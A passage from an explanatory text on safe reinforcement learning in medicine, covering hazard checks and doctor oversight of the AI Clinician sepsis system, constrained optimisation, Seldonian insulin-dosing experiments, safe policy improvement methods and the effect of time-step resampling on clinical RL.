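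Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, said OVISS shows that patients do better when vasopressin starts earlier, not that reinforcement learning is better than clinicians at these decisions. Her conclusion still goes further than the data allow, because doctors who start vasopressin early may differ in other ways, such as watching their patients more closely. Kalimouttou and colleagues mention this possibility and say that bedside use would first require randomised trials. Randomisation would prevent doctors' unrecorded impressions from influencing which patients are treated under the rule.

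## Hazard checks and doctors' oversight of the sepsis system

Researchers can use hospital records to check how often the AI Clinician recommends something that doctors consider plainly dangerous, even though the records could not settle whether it would save lives. The check requires a list of dangerous decisions, but no estimate of what would have happened to the patients. Some of the system's developers made such a list with safety engineers from the University of York, and *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reports the results.

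### Four dangerous decisions

The team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method that starts from the ways a whole system could hurt someone and derives from each a requirement that the learned part must meet. Because there were no agreed doses for sepsis and no good simulator for finding dose limits, the team used expert opinion and published research to define four extreme cases of giving too little or too much of each drug.

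Each hazard became a condition that a computer can check in the records. Arterial pressure here is the mean pressure in the arteries. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, is a rough sign of how much fluid the circulation holds. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | Times patients were in this condition | How often doctors made the decision |
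|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure left untreated | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| Too much vasopressor | Arterial pressure above 95 | Highest dose level (above 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute) | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Missing fluid | Arterial pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Too much fluid | Arterial pressure 75 or more, central venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres already accumulated | Highest dose level (above 240 ml an hour) | 9,409 | 37% |

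Across 984,269 decision points in the MIMIC-III records, doctors made one of these hazardous decisions 21,489 times (2.2%), and the AI Clinician would have done so 20,079 times. It did better than doctors on three of the hazards, but the difference on missing fluid was not statistically significant. There is no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so the team repeated the comparison over a range of cut-offs and got the same pattern. The significance test overstates the certainty because it treats every decision as independent, although many came from the same patient.

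It is also unclear how many of the doctors' flagged decisions were mistakes. Patients with untreated low blood pressure tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when circulation is poor. Doctors may have tolerated low pressure in people who otherwise seemed well. Some patients were probably at the end of life, and doctors may deliberately keep pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages. A lower count of flagged decisions is therefore weak evidence of fewer injuries, and the study did not compare patients' outcomes after safe and unsafe decisions.

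### Retraining with a penalty

The original system learned from survival alone. For the new version, the team subtracted 30 points whenever a recorded decision met one of the four conditions. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the policy. The retrained system recommended more low-dose vasopressor and made 18,929 flagged decisions, 12% fewer than doctors and 6% fewer than the original AI.

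Festor and colleagues conclude that safety improved without much loss of performance. They base the performance claim on off-policy estimates of 90 points for the new policy, 99.5 for the old one and 0 for doctors. If survival still earned 100 points, as in the original system, 99.5 would mean that almost no patients die under the old policy. The fall in flagged decisions is more reliable because these can be counted directly, but nearly 19,000 remained after retraining designed to remove them.

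An algorithm can still choose a dangerous action that carries a penalty. Suppose that survival earns 100 points, death loses 100, and there is no discounting. A treatment with survival chance p is then worth 200p − 100 points, so a penalty of 30 points equals 15 percentage points of survival. If the model estimates 60% survival with a safe dose and 80% with a flagged one, the safe dose is worth 20 points and the flagged dose 60 − 30 = 30, so the algorithm picks the flagged dose. It would do so even if the 80% estimate came from a few lucky patients.

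The way the system groups patients may also have contributed. The original AI Clinician gave the same advice to everyone in each of its 750 groups. If the retrained version kept those groups, a patient with a pressure of 54 could be in the same group as patients at 60 and so get the same recommended dose.

### Forbidding harm, limiting it or pricing it

A *hard exclusion* removes the action from the list of options. For example, when arterial pressure is above 95, the software would choose only among the lower vasopressor doses, whatever the estimated benefit of the highest. A penalty has the same effect if it is larger than any possible gain, which in the example above means more than 200 points. With either approach, the rare patient who needs the excluded dose cannot get it from the system.

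Exclusion can rule out an action, but not an event that happens partly by chance, such as a fall in blood pressure, because every treatment carries some risk of it. Giving the event a huge penalty instead can make the algorithm accept too many deaths to avoid it. If the penalty for each fall is 1,000 points, a treatment that raises the risk by two percentage points has its average score reduced by 20 points, the same reduction as for a ten-percentage-point drop in survival. The algorithm would therefore accept up to ten more deaths per hundred patients to prevent two falls in blood pressure.

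A *constrained Markov decision process* avoids this exchange rate by counting harm separately from reward. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define the task as

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where r is the reward, c is the cost (for example, 1 for each dangerous fall in pressure), γ is the discount factor and d is the limit. E means the average over patients and chance.

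Suppose a cautious policy saves 70 patients in 100 with no dangerous falls, a bold policy saves 80 with 20 dangerous falls, and the hospital allows at most 5 such falls per 100 patients. If these are the only two policies, the best solution is to treat a randomly chosen quarter of patients boldly and the rest cautiously, which saves 72.5 in 100. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the optimal policy in such problems may have to randomise in this way. Doctors might well object to choosing at random who faces the risk.

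No fixed penalty enforces the limit of 5 falls. The bold policy gains 10 survivors but causes 20 falls, so if the penalty for a fall is less than half the value of a survivor, the algorithm treats everyone boldly and breaks the limit. If the penalty is higher, it treats everyone cautiously. At exactly half, all mixtures of the two score the same. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Position* that the same can happen in a simple problem with a continuous range of choices, where every penalty produces a policy that either breaks the limit or gives up far more performance than the limit requires.

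They recommend methods that adjust the penalty during training. The usual rule is

new penalty = old penalty + step size × (measured harm − limit),

with zero as the minimum. The penalty rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls when there is room to spare. If the training uses past records, the early breaches hurt nobody. If the algorithm learns on patients, they are real injuries. Ramirez and colleagues add an argument about accountability. A limit of 5 falls per 100 patients is a claim that others can check, whereas lowering a penalty from 30 to 20 relaxes the requirement just as surely and can pass for routine tuning.

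The limit still caps only the average, so all five falls could happen to one patient. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes another kind of limit, which caps the probability of any breach during a course of treatment.

More recent sepsis research measures safety separately from reward, but someone still has to choose the thresholds. Yan and colleagues require an oxygen saturation of at least 92%, while *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a safety cost only when saturation falls below 88%.

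### Thirty-eight doctors and a mannequin

The AI Clinician's developers intended it to advise doctors, who would make the final decision, so safety depends on whether doctors recognise bad advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested this in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) by putting 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

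Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, first without advice and then after seeing a recommendation on a screen. The researchers had written the recommendations. Four were safe, and two were extreme under- or overdoses. The doctors believed the advice came from an AI tool that had done well on past records but had not yet been tested on current patients. Finally, the doctors said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

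Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice in the study's abstract includes cases in which doctors only asked for a senior opinion. Of 76 unsafe recommendations, the doctors' own decisions would have let about 13 go ahead, and in about six of those cases the doctor did not ask for a senior opinion.

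Doctors often asked for help. Those with less than five years of intensive-care experience did so in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for their seniors. Doctors also asked more often when the advice was unsafe (57%) than when it was safe (36%). This suggests that a hospital should let junior doctors use such a tool only when a senior colleague is available, which may be difficult at night.

Colleagues can also weaken a doctor's judgement. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about stopping the treatment. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted a dose they had first rejected.

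Oversight in practice is probably worse than these rates suggest. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and each patient required only one decision. One recommendation in three was unsafe, so the doctors had frequent reminders to be careful. After weeks of good advice, they might check less closely.

### Whether explanations helped

The screen also showed four explanations for each recommendation: how much better the algorithm rated it than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important patient measurements, and the three past cases that had most influenced the training. Designers often hope that such information will help doctors spot a faulty recommendation.

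Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, counted *fixations*, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, for the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked. These doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from fixations on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with so few doctors. The doctors also did not look back at the chart or monitor significantly more when the advice was unsafe.

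The doctors nevertheless rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. Hospitals should therefore not rely on user surveys to decide whether explanations make a tool safer.

The experiment gives no evidence that explanations helped doctors reject bad advice, but it was a poor test of whether good explanations could. For a given patient, the explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they contained no clue that the dose was wrong. Nagendran and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with non-clinicians, in which adding an explanation made advice more persuasive whether or not the explanation was good.

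### "A doctor can always overrule it"

Suppose 2% of a system's recommendations are unsafe and doctors respond as they did in the simulation. Out of 10,000 recommendations, 200 would be unsafe, and doctors would stop 166 of those and let 34 through. They would also stop 2,842 of the 9,800 safe ones. Only about one in 18 of their interventions would prevent an unsafe dose, and doctors who keep finding that the recommendations they stopped were safe may start to intervene less.

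Doctors are also unlikely to object to errors that resemble their own habits. In the hospital records, they left very low blood pressure almost untreated more than half the time. If that was a mistake for some of those patients, a system that recommended equally little treatment would be repeating what the doctor was already inclined to do.

Advice that is better than current practice also looks wrong to doctors. A sepsis system can improve on doctors only by sometimes disagreeing with them, so a doctor who blocks every unusual dose removes the benefit along with the danger. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". The simulation could not resolve it, because it counted a dose as unsafe if most specialists would consider it inappropriate. The doctors' own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely, so agreement with the doctor on duty is a poor test of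 advice. Doctors overrule advice most dependably when it is grossly wrong, and hard exclusions can also catch those errors.

### Systems that abstain or ask

In the simulation, doctors had to notice the danger themselves. In another design, the algorithm does part of that job by acting only in familiar situations and otherwise doing nothing or asking for help. Oralytics, an algorithm that learned during a dental health trial, had a simpler automatic fallback.

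Liaw and Plaut work out the case in which nobody is available to ask. Their algorithm draws a boundary around the situations it knows and always abstains outside it. It divides the inside into small cells of similar situations, records the average result of acting in each, and abstains in a cell for good once

average result + margin for chance + largest possible variation within the cell < 0.

If the margin is 1.2 and the variation is 0.5, an average of −1 gives a total of 0.7, so the algorithm keeps acting. An average of −2 gives a total of −0.3, so it stops. Inside the boundary, the algorithm therefore keeps acting until the data prove that acting is harmful.

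Liaw and Plaut prove that the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero when situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution and similar situations have similar results. Apart from logarithmic factors and losses from abstaining outside the boundary, their bound on average regret is proportional to T^(−1/(n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. With one measurement, halving the bound takes 8 times as many decisions. With the AI Clinician's 48 variables, it takes 2⁵⁰ times as many, or about a million billion.

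The result fits intensive care badly for two reasons. It assumes independence, but successive measurements from one patient are not independent. The boundary also widens as the planned number of decisions grows, because a longer run can make up for a larger single loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model any error stops being catastrophic if the run is long enough, but a long run does not help the patient who suffers the error.

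Plaut and colleagues' algorithm handles sequential decisions, including those with permanent effects, when an expert is available. It predicts what the expert would do and searches for a similar earlier situation in which the expert did that. If it finds none close enough, it queries the expert and follows the answer. It also queries the expert at random from time to time. They prove that the algorithm's shortfall in total reward relative to the expert and its number of queries both grow more slowly than T, the number of time steps.

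These results assume an expert who always answers, a reliable measure of similarity, and an action that stays nearly as safe when the situation changes slightly. Here too, learning is slower with more measurements. After T decisions with n measurements, the bound on the share of decisions where the algorithm asks the expert is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, after a million decisions this is about 3% with one measurement and 87% with 48. The guarantee compares the algorithm with the expert, so if the expert leaves dangerously low blood pressure untreated, the algorithm can learn to do the same.

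### From shadow running to the bedside

A hospital can test a system on current patients without affecting their care by running it in *shadow mode*. The software processes live or recent records, but the doctors on duty never see its recommendations. The UK Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to do this at two hospital trusts, and an ethics committee gave a favourable opinion in January 2022. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, the researchers showed batches of patient data to off-duty intensive-care doctors.

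Shadow running can reveal missing measurements, software faults and dangerous recommendations for patients unlike those in the American training data. It can also show how often the AI disagrees with doctors, but not which treatment is better, because every patient still receives the doctor's treatment and the outcome of the AI's alternative can only be estimated off-policy.

The next step, XP2, was to run the system in real time at the bedside in four London intensive-care units, to find out whether the set-up was workable before a large randomised trial. It was to have 64 participants, counting both patients and senior doctors. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the study as not yet enrolling. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the official registry entry retrieved in June 2026, gives its status as "unknown". The study was due to run from February to June 2023, and the entry has not changed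 since its first month. There is no public evidence that XP2 began. The shadow study's own entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, still lists it as enrolling.

The best-known sepsis policy has no reported results from the bedside eight years after its publication. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* says that such models need prospective studies that measure safety before they guide treatment, and that most of their output should be treated as hypotheses until then.

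### Software that changes after approval

A system that reached the bedside would probably need retraining as patients and treatments changed, but an approval covers only the version the regulator examined. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since a 2022 amendment to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan*. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission. FDA guidance says the plan should also cover how the manufacturer will test and introduce the changes, and their benefits and risks.

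The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires the body that certified a device to approve changes that could affect its safety or performance. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not require a new assessment when a high-risk system keeps learning after release, provided that the provider specified the changes in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Under either law, occasional retraining followed by a fixed set of hazard tests would be easier to approve than a policy that changes after every patient.

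## Insulin dosing with statistical guarantees and a simulator

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that moves sugar from the blood into the body's cells, so they have to take it by injection or pump. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over the years, while too much causes *hypoglycaemia*, or low blood sugar, which can quickly lead to confusion, coma or death. As in sepsis, each dose affects the later ones. Unlike sepsis researchers, insulin researchers have an accepted simulator where they can test a policy before any patient receives it.

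### A simulator in place of animal trials

The UVA/Padova simulator uses equations to model how a body with type 1 diabetes responds to meals and insulin. It contains 300 virtual patients, each with its own values for features such as insulin sensitivity, stored sugar and the speed at which the stomach empties. Given a schedule of meals and doses, it calculates how blood sugar changes through the day. According to *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, regulators accept it as a substitute for animal studies before human trials, including for "artificial pancreas" systems that adjust an insulin pump automatically. They do not accept it as a substitute for human trials.

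The simulator covers only type 1 diabetes. In the experiments described below, its simulated patients ate meals of varying size at varying times, but they did not exercise, catch infections or forget injections.

The official software is closed, so many researchers use SimGlucose, a free approximation of the 2008 version with 30 simulated patients. The Seldonian Toolkit's tutorial for programmers, *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, warns that many of these patients reach physically impossible blood sugar levels within a few hours at every reasonable setting. The regulators accepted the official software, not SimGlucose, so a result from SimGlucose is weaker evidence.

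Even with an imperfect simulator, researchers can run a learned policy and check whether it performs as predicted from past records. This lets them test the statistical methods meant to keep bad policies away from patients.

### One candidate, tested on data held back

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, describe a method that replaces the current policy only when past data give strong evidence for a new one. The user chooses a minimum performance, usually that of the current policy, and an acceptable error rate, such as 5%. The method then has four steps:

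1. Put one-fifth of the recorded courses of treatment in a training set and hold back the rest.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate, the policy with the best estimated performance among those that look likely to pass the coming test.
3. Estimate the candidate's performance on the held-back records by importance sampling, and calculate a 95% lower confidence bound.
4. If the bound is at least the required minimum, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and leave the current policy in place.

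The held-back data can be used for only one test of one policy. If a hospital instead tested 20 policies, each just below the required standard, and each test had an independent 5% chance of a false pass, there would be a 64% chance that at least one policy passed.

When there are few records, the search in step 2 tends to find a policy that did well on the training set by luck and then fails the test. To prevent this, the method can restrict the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one. For example, if doctors now choose a treatment 40% of the time and the new policy makes up half of the mixture, the mixture must choose that treatment between 20% and 70% of the time. The method sets the new policy's share by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training set and checks on the rest.

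The guarantee assumes that future patients will resemble past ones and respond to treatment in the same way. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only approximate when this assumption is false. They tested the method on two standard toy problems and on advertising data, where being wrong about the future does little harm.

### How many people a guarantee requires

The simplest lower bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that patients are independent and that outcomes lie in a known range. If outcomes run from 0 to b, the 95% lower bound after n patients is

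average outcome − b × √(ln 20 / 2n).

Suppose a hospital scores recovery from 0 to 1 and knows that current practice averages 0.60. Patients who receive a new policy average 0.65. To certify an improvement, the hospital needs a margin of error no larger than 0.05, which takes about 600 patients. Even then, a policy with a true average of 0.65 would pass only about half the time, because its estimated average is about as likely to fall below 0.65 as above it. If the hospital must also estimate the current average from a second group, each group needs about 1,200 patients.

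These figures apply when patients receive the new policy. Importance sampling instead multiplies each recorded outcome by a weight, so b becomes the largest possible weight, and the number of patients needed grows with its square. If the largest weight is 10, the number rises from 600 to 60,000. In the earlier example of ten coin-toss decisions, where the largest weight was 1,024, it would be about 630 million.

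The 2015 method has a tighter bound. It counts any weighted outcome above a threshold as equal to the threshold. Since the scores cannot be negative, this can only lower the average, so the lower bound remains valid. The method uses one-twentieth of the test data to choose the threshold.

Another option is a t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed. If the recovery scores in the example had a standard deviation of 0.2, a t-test would need about 45 patients instead of 600. The assumption is reasonable for large samples of ordinary outcomes, but less so when a few heavily weighted patients dominate the average. Thomas and colleagues call a method "semi-safe" when its guarantee depends on such an approximation. On one toy problem, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the fully safe version needed 900 recorded attempts to improve the policy, or 400 when it restricted the search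 to mixtures. A semi-safe version based on bootstrapping could improve the policy with as few as 50.

### A limit on low blood sugar

The 2015 method protects only the reward. In 2019, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the idea to any harm that a user can measure. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if

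Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns, and δ is the accepted error rate. The function g measures harm, on a scale where any value above zero is unacceptable. In the version for sequential decisions, it is the expected harm under the new policy minus that under the old one. A doctor does not have to know which policies are dangerous, only how to recognise a bad day. In UMass Amherst's account of the work, Philip Thomas says a user could tell the machine "don't make changes that would increase the frequency of hypoglycemia".

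The insulin experiment used the official simulator and a *bolus calculator*, a formula that tells a person how much insulin to inject before a meal:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR.

CF is how much one unit of insulin lowers blood sugar, and CR is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit covers. The target blood sugar was 108 milligrams per decilitre. If blood sugar is 158, the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate, CF is 12.5 and CR is 10, the dose is (158 − 108)/12.5 + 60/10 = 4 + 6 = 10 units. Reducing CR to 8.5 raises the dose to about 11 units. The experiment concentrated on one virtual adult, for whom a CR of about 10 worked well and 8.5 often caused low blood sugar.

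A hypothetical doctor allowed a CR between 8.5 and 11 and a CF between 10 and 15, and the calculator used a random pair of values from these ranges each day. The algorithm then considered 27 narrower pairs of ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area. Importance sampling was simple because the calculator chose settings only once a day. The basic estimate for each narrower pair was the average over the days whose settings fell inside it, about one day in four. A correction from a rough model of the patient made the estimates less variable.

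With only 27 candidates, the algorithm could test them all on the same days without holding data back. It divided the permitted error of 5% equally among 28 estimates, one for each candidate and one for the doctor's original range, which left about 0.18% for each. Among the candidates that passed, it returned the one with the best estimated overall control of blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues class the algorithm as *quasi-Seldonian* because it used t-tests.

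In 200 repetitions, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never returned settings that increased low blood sugar. A comparison algorithm without the safety test often did when it had little data, even though its reward also penalised low blood sugar. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes found an acceptable change within a month, began to do so frequently at roughly 75 days, and always did within about five months. The comparison algorithm also took about 75 days to become safe 95% of the time, so the guarantee added little waiting time.

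The experiment also shows how narrow such a guarantee is. Time with high blood sugar went up because the safety limit did not cover it. When the researchers set a limit on high blood sugar instead, the algorithm met that limit. The baseline was a random choice from the doctor's range, which included dangerous settings, so a new policy could pass and still be worse than one sensible fixed setting. The guarantee also covered only the change of policy, not the months of random settings the virtual patient went through to supply the data.

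A larger search can require much more data. The Seldonian Toolkit tutorial repeats the experiment on a SimGlucose patient, with a candidate range that can lie anywhere inside the doctor's range. In 100 repetitions, the algorithm again never broke the limit. It found its first solutions with about 15 days of data but needed about 1,000 days to find one every time. A real person's body and habits would probably change over nearly three years, which would undermine the assumption that the future resembles the past. In an earlier attempt, the programmers also let the algorithm choose the size of the range, and it shrank the range until only a few lucky days fell inside.

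### Keeping current practice where data are thin

A test of the whole policy either accepts or rejects all of it, so a new policy that improves treatment in ten common situations may fail because its effect in one rare situation is uncertain. *Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB; Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) makes this decision separately for each action in each state.

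The user sets a minimum number of records. If an action has fewer records than this in a given state, the new policy must choose it with the same probability as current practice does. The algorithm gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the minimum.

Suppose doctors give patients in a particular state dose A 60% of the time, dose B 30% and dose C 10%. The records for that state contain 300 uses of A, 150 of B and four of C, and all four uses of C succeeded. An ordinary algorithm might switch everyone to C, while a pessimistic one would avoid C because it has so few records. If SPIBB is set to require at least 50 recorded uses before changing how often a dose is given, it continues to give C to 10% of patients and gives the other 90% whichever of A and B has worked better. If every dose falls below that minimum in a state, SPIBB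 leaves current practice there unchanged.

SPIBB can find improvements where a test of the whole policy would return "No Solution Found", but its guarantee depends on the minimum number of records it requires. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of 50 records of an outcome between 0 and 1 is uncertain by about ±0.19, and such errors can accumulate over a sequence of decisions. A higher minimum strengthens the guarantee but leaves less room for improvement. SPIBB also assumes that the records contain the reasons for the doctors' decisions, so the confounding described for sepsis can bias its results even in states with thousands of patients.

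Thomas and colleagues point out that such methods protect only against a fall in the reward. In 2021, Satija, Thomas, Pineau and Laroche published a version that adds separate safety limits.

### Checking the results more than once

A clinic that receives "No Solution Found" will collect more data and try again. If it tests a new candidate every month for a year, each time on fresh data and with a 5% chance of approving a policy that is slightly too weak, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Thomas and colleagues state that the guarantee in their repeated version applies to each proposal separately.

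Their preferred version also reuses old test data in later rounds, because waiting for a new set each time would be slow. Each test result affects which policy collects the next data, and those data affect the next candidate, so the test data influence the choice of a policy they are later used to test. The researchers expect this effect to be small compared with how conservative their bound already is, but the strict guarantee holds only until the policy first changes.

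Bongers, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, describes the same problem when someone repeatedly compares just two policies. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the number of patients does not depend on the results. Anyone who stops as soon as the interval looks favourable is more likely to stop when chance has made the new policy look good.

If a clinic knows that it will check 12 times, it can allow each check a 5%/12 chance of error. In the Hoeffding example, this raises the requirement from 600 to about 1,100 patients. If it does not know how often it will check, it can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that has a 95% chance of all containing the true value. Such methods are called *anytime-valid*. A crude way to build a confidence sequence is to allow a 5%/(n(n + 1)) chance of error after the nth patient. These chances add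 up to 5% however long the study runs, so the clinic may check after every patient and stop whenever it likes. However, the margin is wider and takes about 3,900 patients to shrink to 0.05, though more refined sequences need fewer.

Bongers has derived confidence sequences for off-policy evaluation, in work still in progress in 2026. In a simple grid game with repeated checks, the probability that an ordinary confidence interval had missed the true value at least once eventually rose above the permitted rate. The confidence sequence kept that probability within the limit. The sequences are asymptotic, so they are only approximately valid and need large samples. They also do not address the shortage of matching patients in long courses of treatment.

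### Better on average, worse for some

A policy can pass all these tests and still leave some people worse off than before. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) give an example of four patients who each face two successive choices between surgery and medication. Giving everyone surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30 points, but in half of the choices surgery is worse for the patient than medication would have been. Using surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 and the share of harmful choices to a quarter.

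Nobody can count these cases directly, because each person receives only one of the two treatments at a time. Suppose a large randomised trial finds that a new treatment works for 60% of people and the old one for 50%. The new treatment might help an extra 10% and harm nobody, or 40% of people might do well only on the old treatment and 50% only on the new one. Both possibilities would produce the same trial results, so switching everyone to the new treatment could harm anywhere from none to 40% of the population.

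Li and colleagues estimate the harm rate by assuming a correlation, ρ, between a person's outcomes under the two treatments. If both outcomes are normally distributed, the harm rate is

Φ((old average − new average) / σ), with σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂,

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes and Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If the new treatment is better by 0.5 and both standard deviations are 1, the formula gives a harm rate of 36% when ρ is 0 and 13% when ρ is 0.9. The data cannot reveal ρ, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. Their algorithm subtracts a multiple of the estimated harm rate from the reward and then learns a policy in the usual way.

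The method was tested on computer-generated records of 8,916 HIV patients. A policy that ignored individual harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27%, relative to a fixed reference treatment. With ρ set to 0 and a moderate penalty, the outcome fell to 5.32 and the harm rate to 12%. A heavier penalty lowered them to 5.10 and 6.5%. However, the results list the same 27% for the first policy at all three values of ρ, although the formula makes the rate depend on ρ, so it is unclear how much the estimated harm depends on an assumption that nobody can check.

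The 2019 insulin experiment avoided part of this problem by learning from one patient's data. It averaged results over that patient's days, so a gain for someone else could not offset a loss for the patient. This protection requires months of data from each patient. Pooling data from many patients would give an answer sooner, but the guarantee would then apply to the group.

### Thirty virtual patients and the four-hour step

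A confidence bound allows for chance, but not for records that misrepresent what happened. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a study from University College London, used simulated patients to measure such errors. It examined the effect of dividing irregular hospital records into equal time steps, as the AI Clinician's developers did.

They first examined real intensive-care records of 12,238 patients on continuous insulin. The median delay between a high blood sugar reading and the resulting increase in insulin was 14 minutes, and between a low reading and the resulting reduction it was 8 minutes. Most readings therefore fall in the same time step as the dose change they led to. Pairing each dose with measurements from the previous step, the recommended fix for the timing error in sepsis data, can then reverse cause and effect. Suppose blood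 sugar jumps at 9:10 a.m. and a nurse raises the insulin at 9:24. If the steps run from 4 to 8 a.m. and from 8 a.m. to noon, the higher dose is paired with the normal readings from before 8 a.m., and the jump appears to follow the dose, as though the extra insulin had caused it. This reversal affected more than 70% of the pairs.

The simulated trial used an adapted version of SimGlucose with 30 virtual patients: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. Eighteen were used for training data, six for tuning the algorithms, and six for the final test. Each simulation lasted 48 hours unless blood sugar reached a dangerous extreme. Decisions came at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours, and each infusion rate stayed constant until the next decision.

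The researchers used a policy in place of a doctor. They trained it online in the simulator and stopped when it reached 70% to 80% of its best performance. It generated 10 million ten-minute steps of treatment, or about 190 years. They prepared these records in four ways: with the original decision times, as separate decisions every ten minutes, in two-hour steps and in four-hour steps.

Three offline algorithms learned from each version. *Behavioural cloning* imitates the recorded decisions. *Conservative Q-learning*, described in the sepsis case, lowers the estimated value of rarely used actions. *Implicit Q-learning* avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions by learning only from those in the data. A *semi-Markov decision process* handles the irregular intervals between decisions by discounting the future according to the time that passes. With a discount factor of 0.99 per ten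 minutes, the value of the next state is multiplied by 0.99 after a ten-minute interval and by 0.94 after an hour.

With the original decision times, both Q-learning methods did substantially better than the simulated doctor. With ten-minute steps, only implicit Q-learning beat the doctor, and only modestly. No algorithm beat the doctor with two-hour steps. With four-hour steps, all three did worse than the doctor, and up to 60% worse than when trained on the original times. When behavioural cloning learned from the two-hour or four-hour data, nearly all its simulated treatments ended early at an extreme blood sugar level.

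The researchers also estimated each policy's performance from the records alone, using fitted Q-evaluation. The estimates were reasonably accurate for the original times and for ten-minute decisions, but 1.5 to 3 times too high for the two-hour and four-hour data. The records covered 190 years of treatment, so a lack of data cannot explain the error. A lower confidence bound computed from the same altered records would not have removed it. The researchers found the problem only by running the policies in the simulator.

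The size of the effect may differ in real hospitals. The simulated decisions came at random times, whereas nurses and doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. The virtual patients also had only a few measurements each, so averaging may have lost a larger share of the useful information than it would in a full hospital record. The study did not test algorithms that, like the AI Clinician, first build a model of the patient.

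### Three human trials in fifty studies

The London researchers also reviewed 50 studies, published between 2016 and 2026, that applied offline reinforcement learning to health records. Forty-three of the studies converted the data to regular time steps, and only one explicitly modelled irregular times between decisions. Forty-five evaluated their policies on past records alone, and two, both on blood sugar control, used a simulator. Three went on to a prospective trial in people.

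One of the three, by Gao and colleagues in 2023, was on electrical brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Another, by Fan and colleagues in 2026, piloted digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery. In the third, *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed an insulin dosing system for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin.

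The UVA/Padova simulator does not cover type 2 diabetes, so the team built a substitute from the records of 12,981 patients. One neural network learned to predict a patient's blood sugar, and a second learned a dosing policy by trying doses on the first. The second network also learned to imitate doctors, which kept its doses within their usual range. On patients from other hospitals, the predictions were wrong by an average of 2.3 millimoles per litre. The target range is 3.9 to 10, so this error is large enough that a patient with a predicted value of 6 could easily be below the safe minimum.

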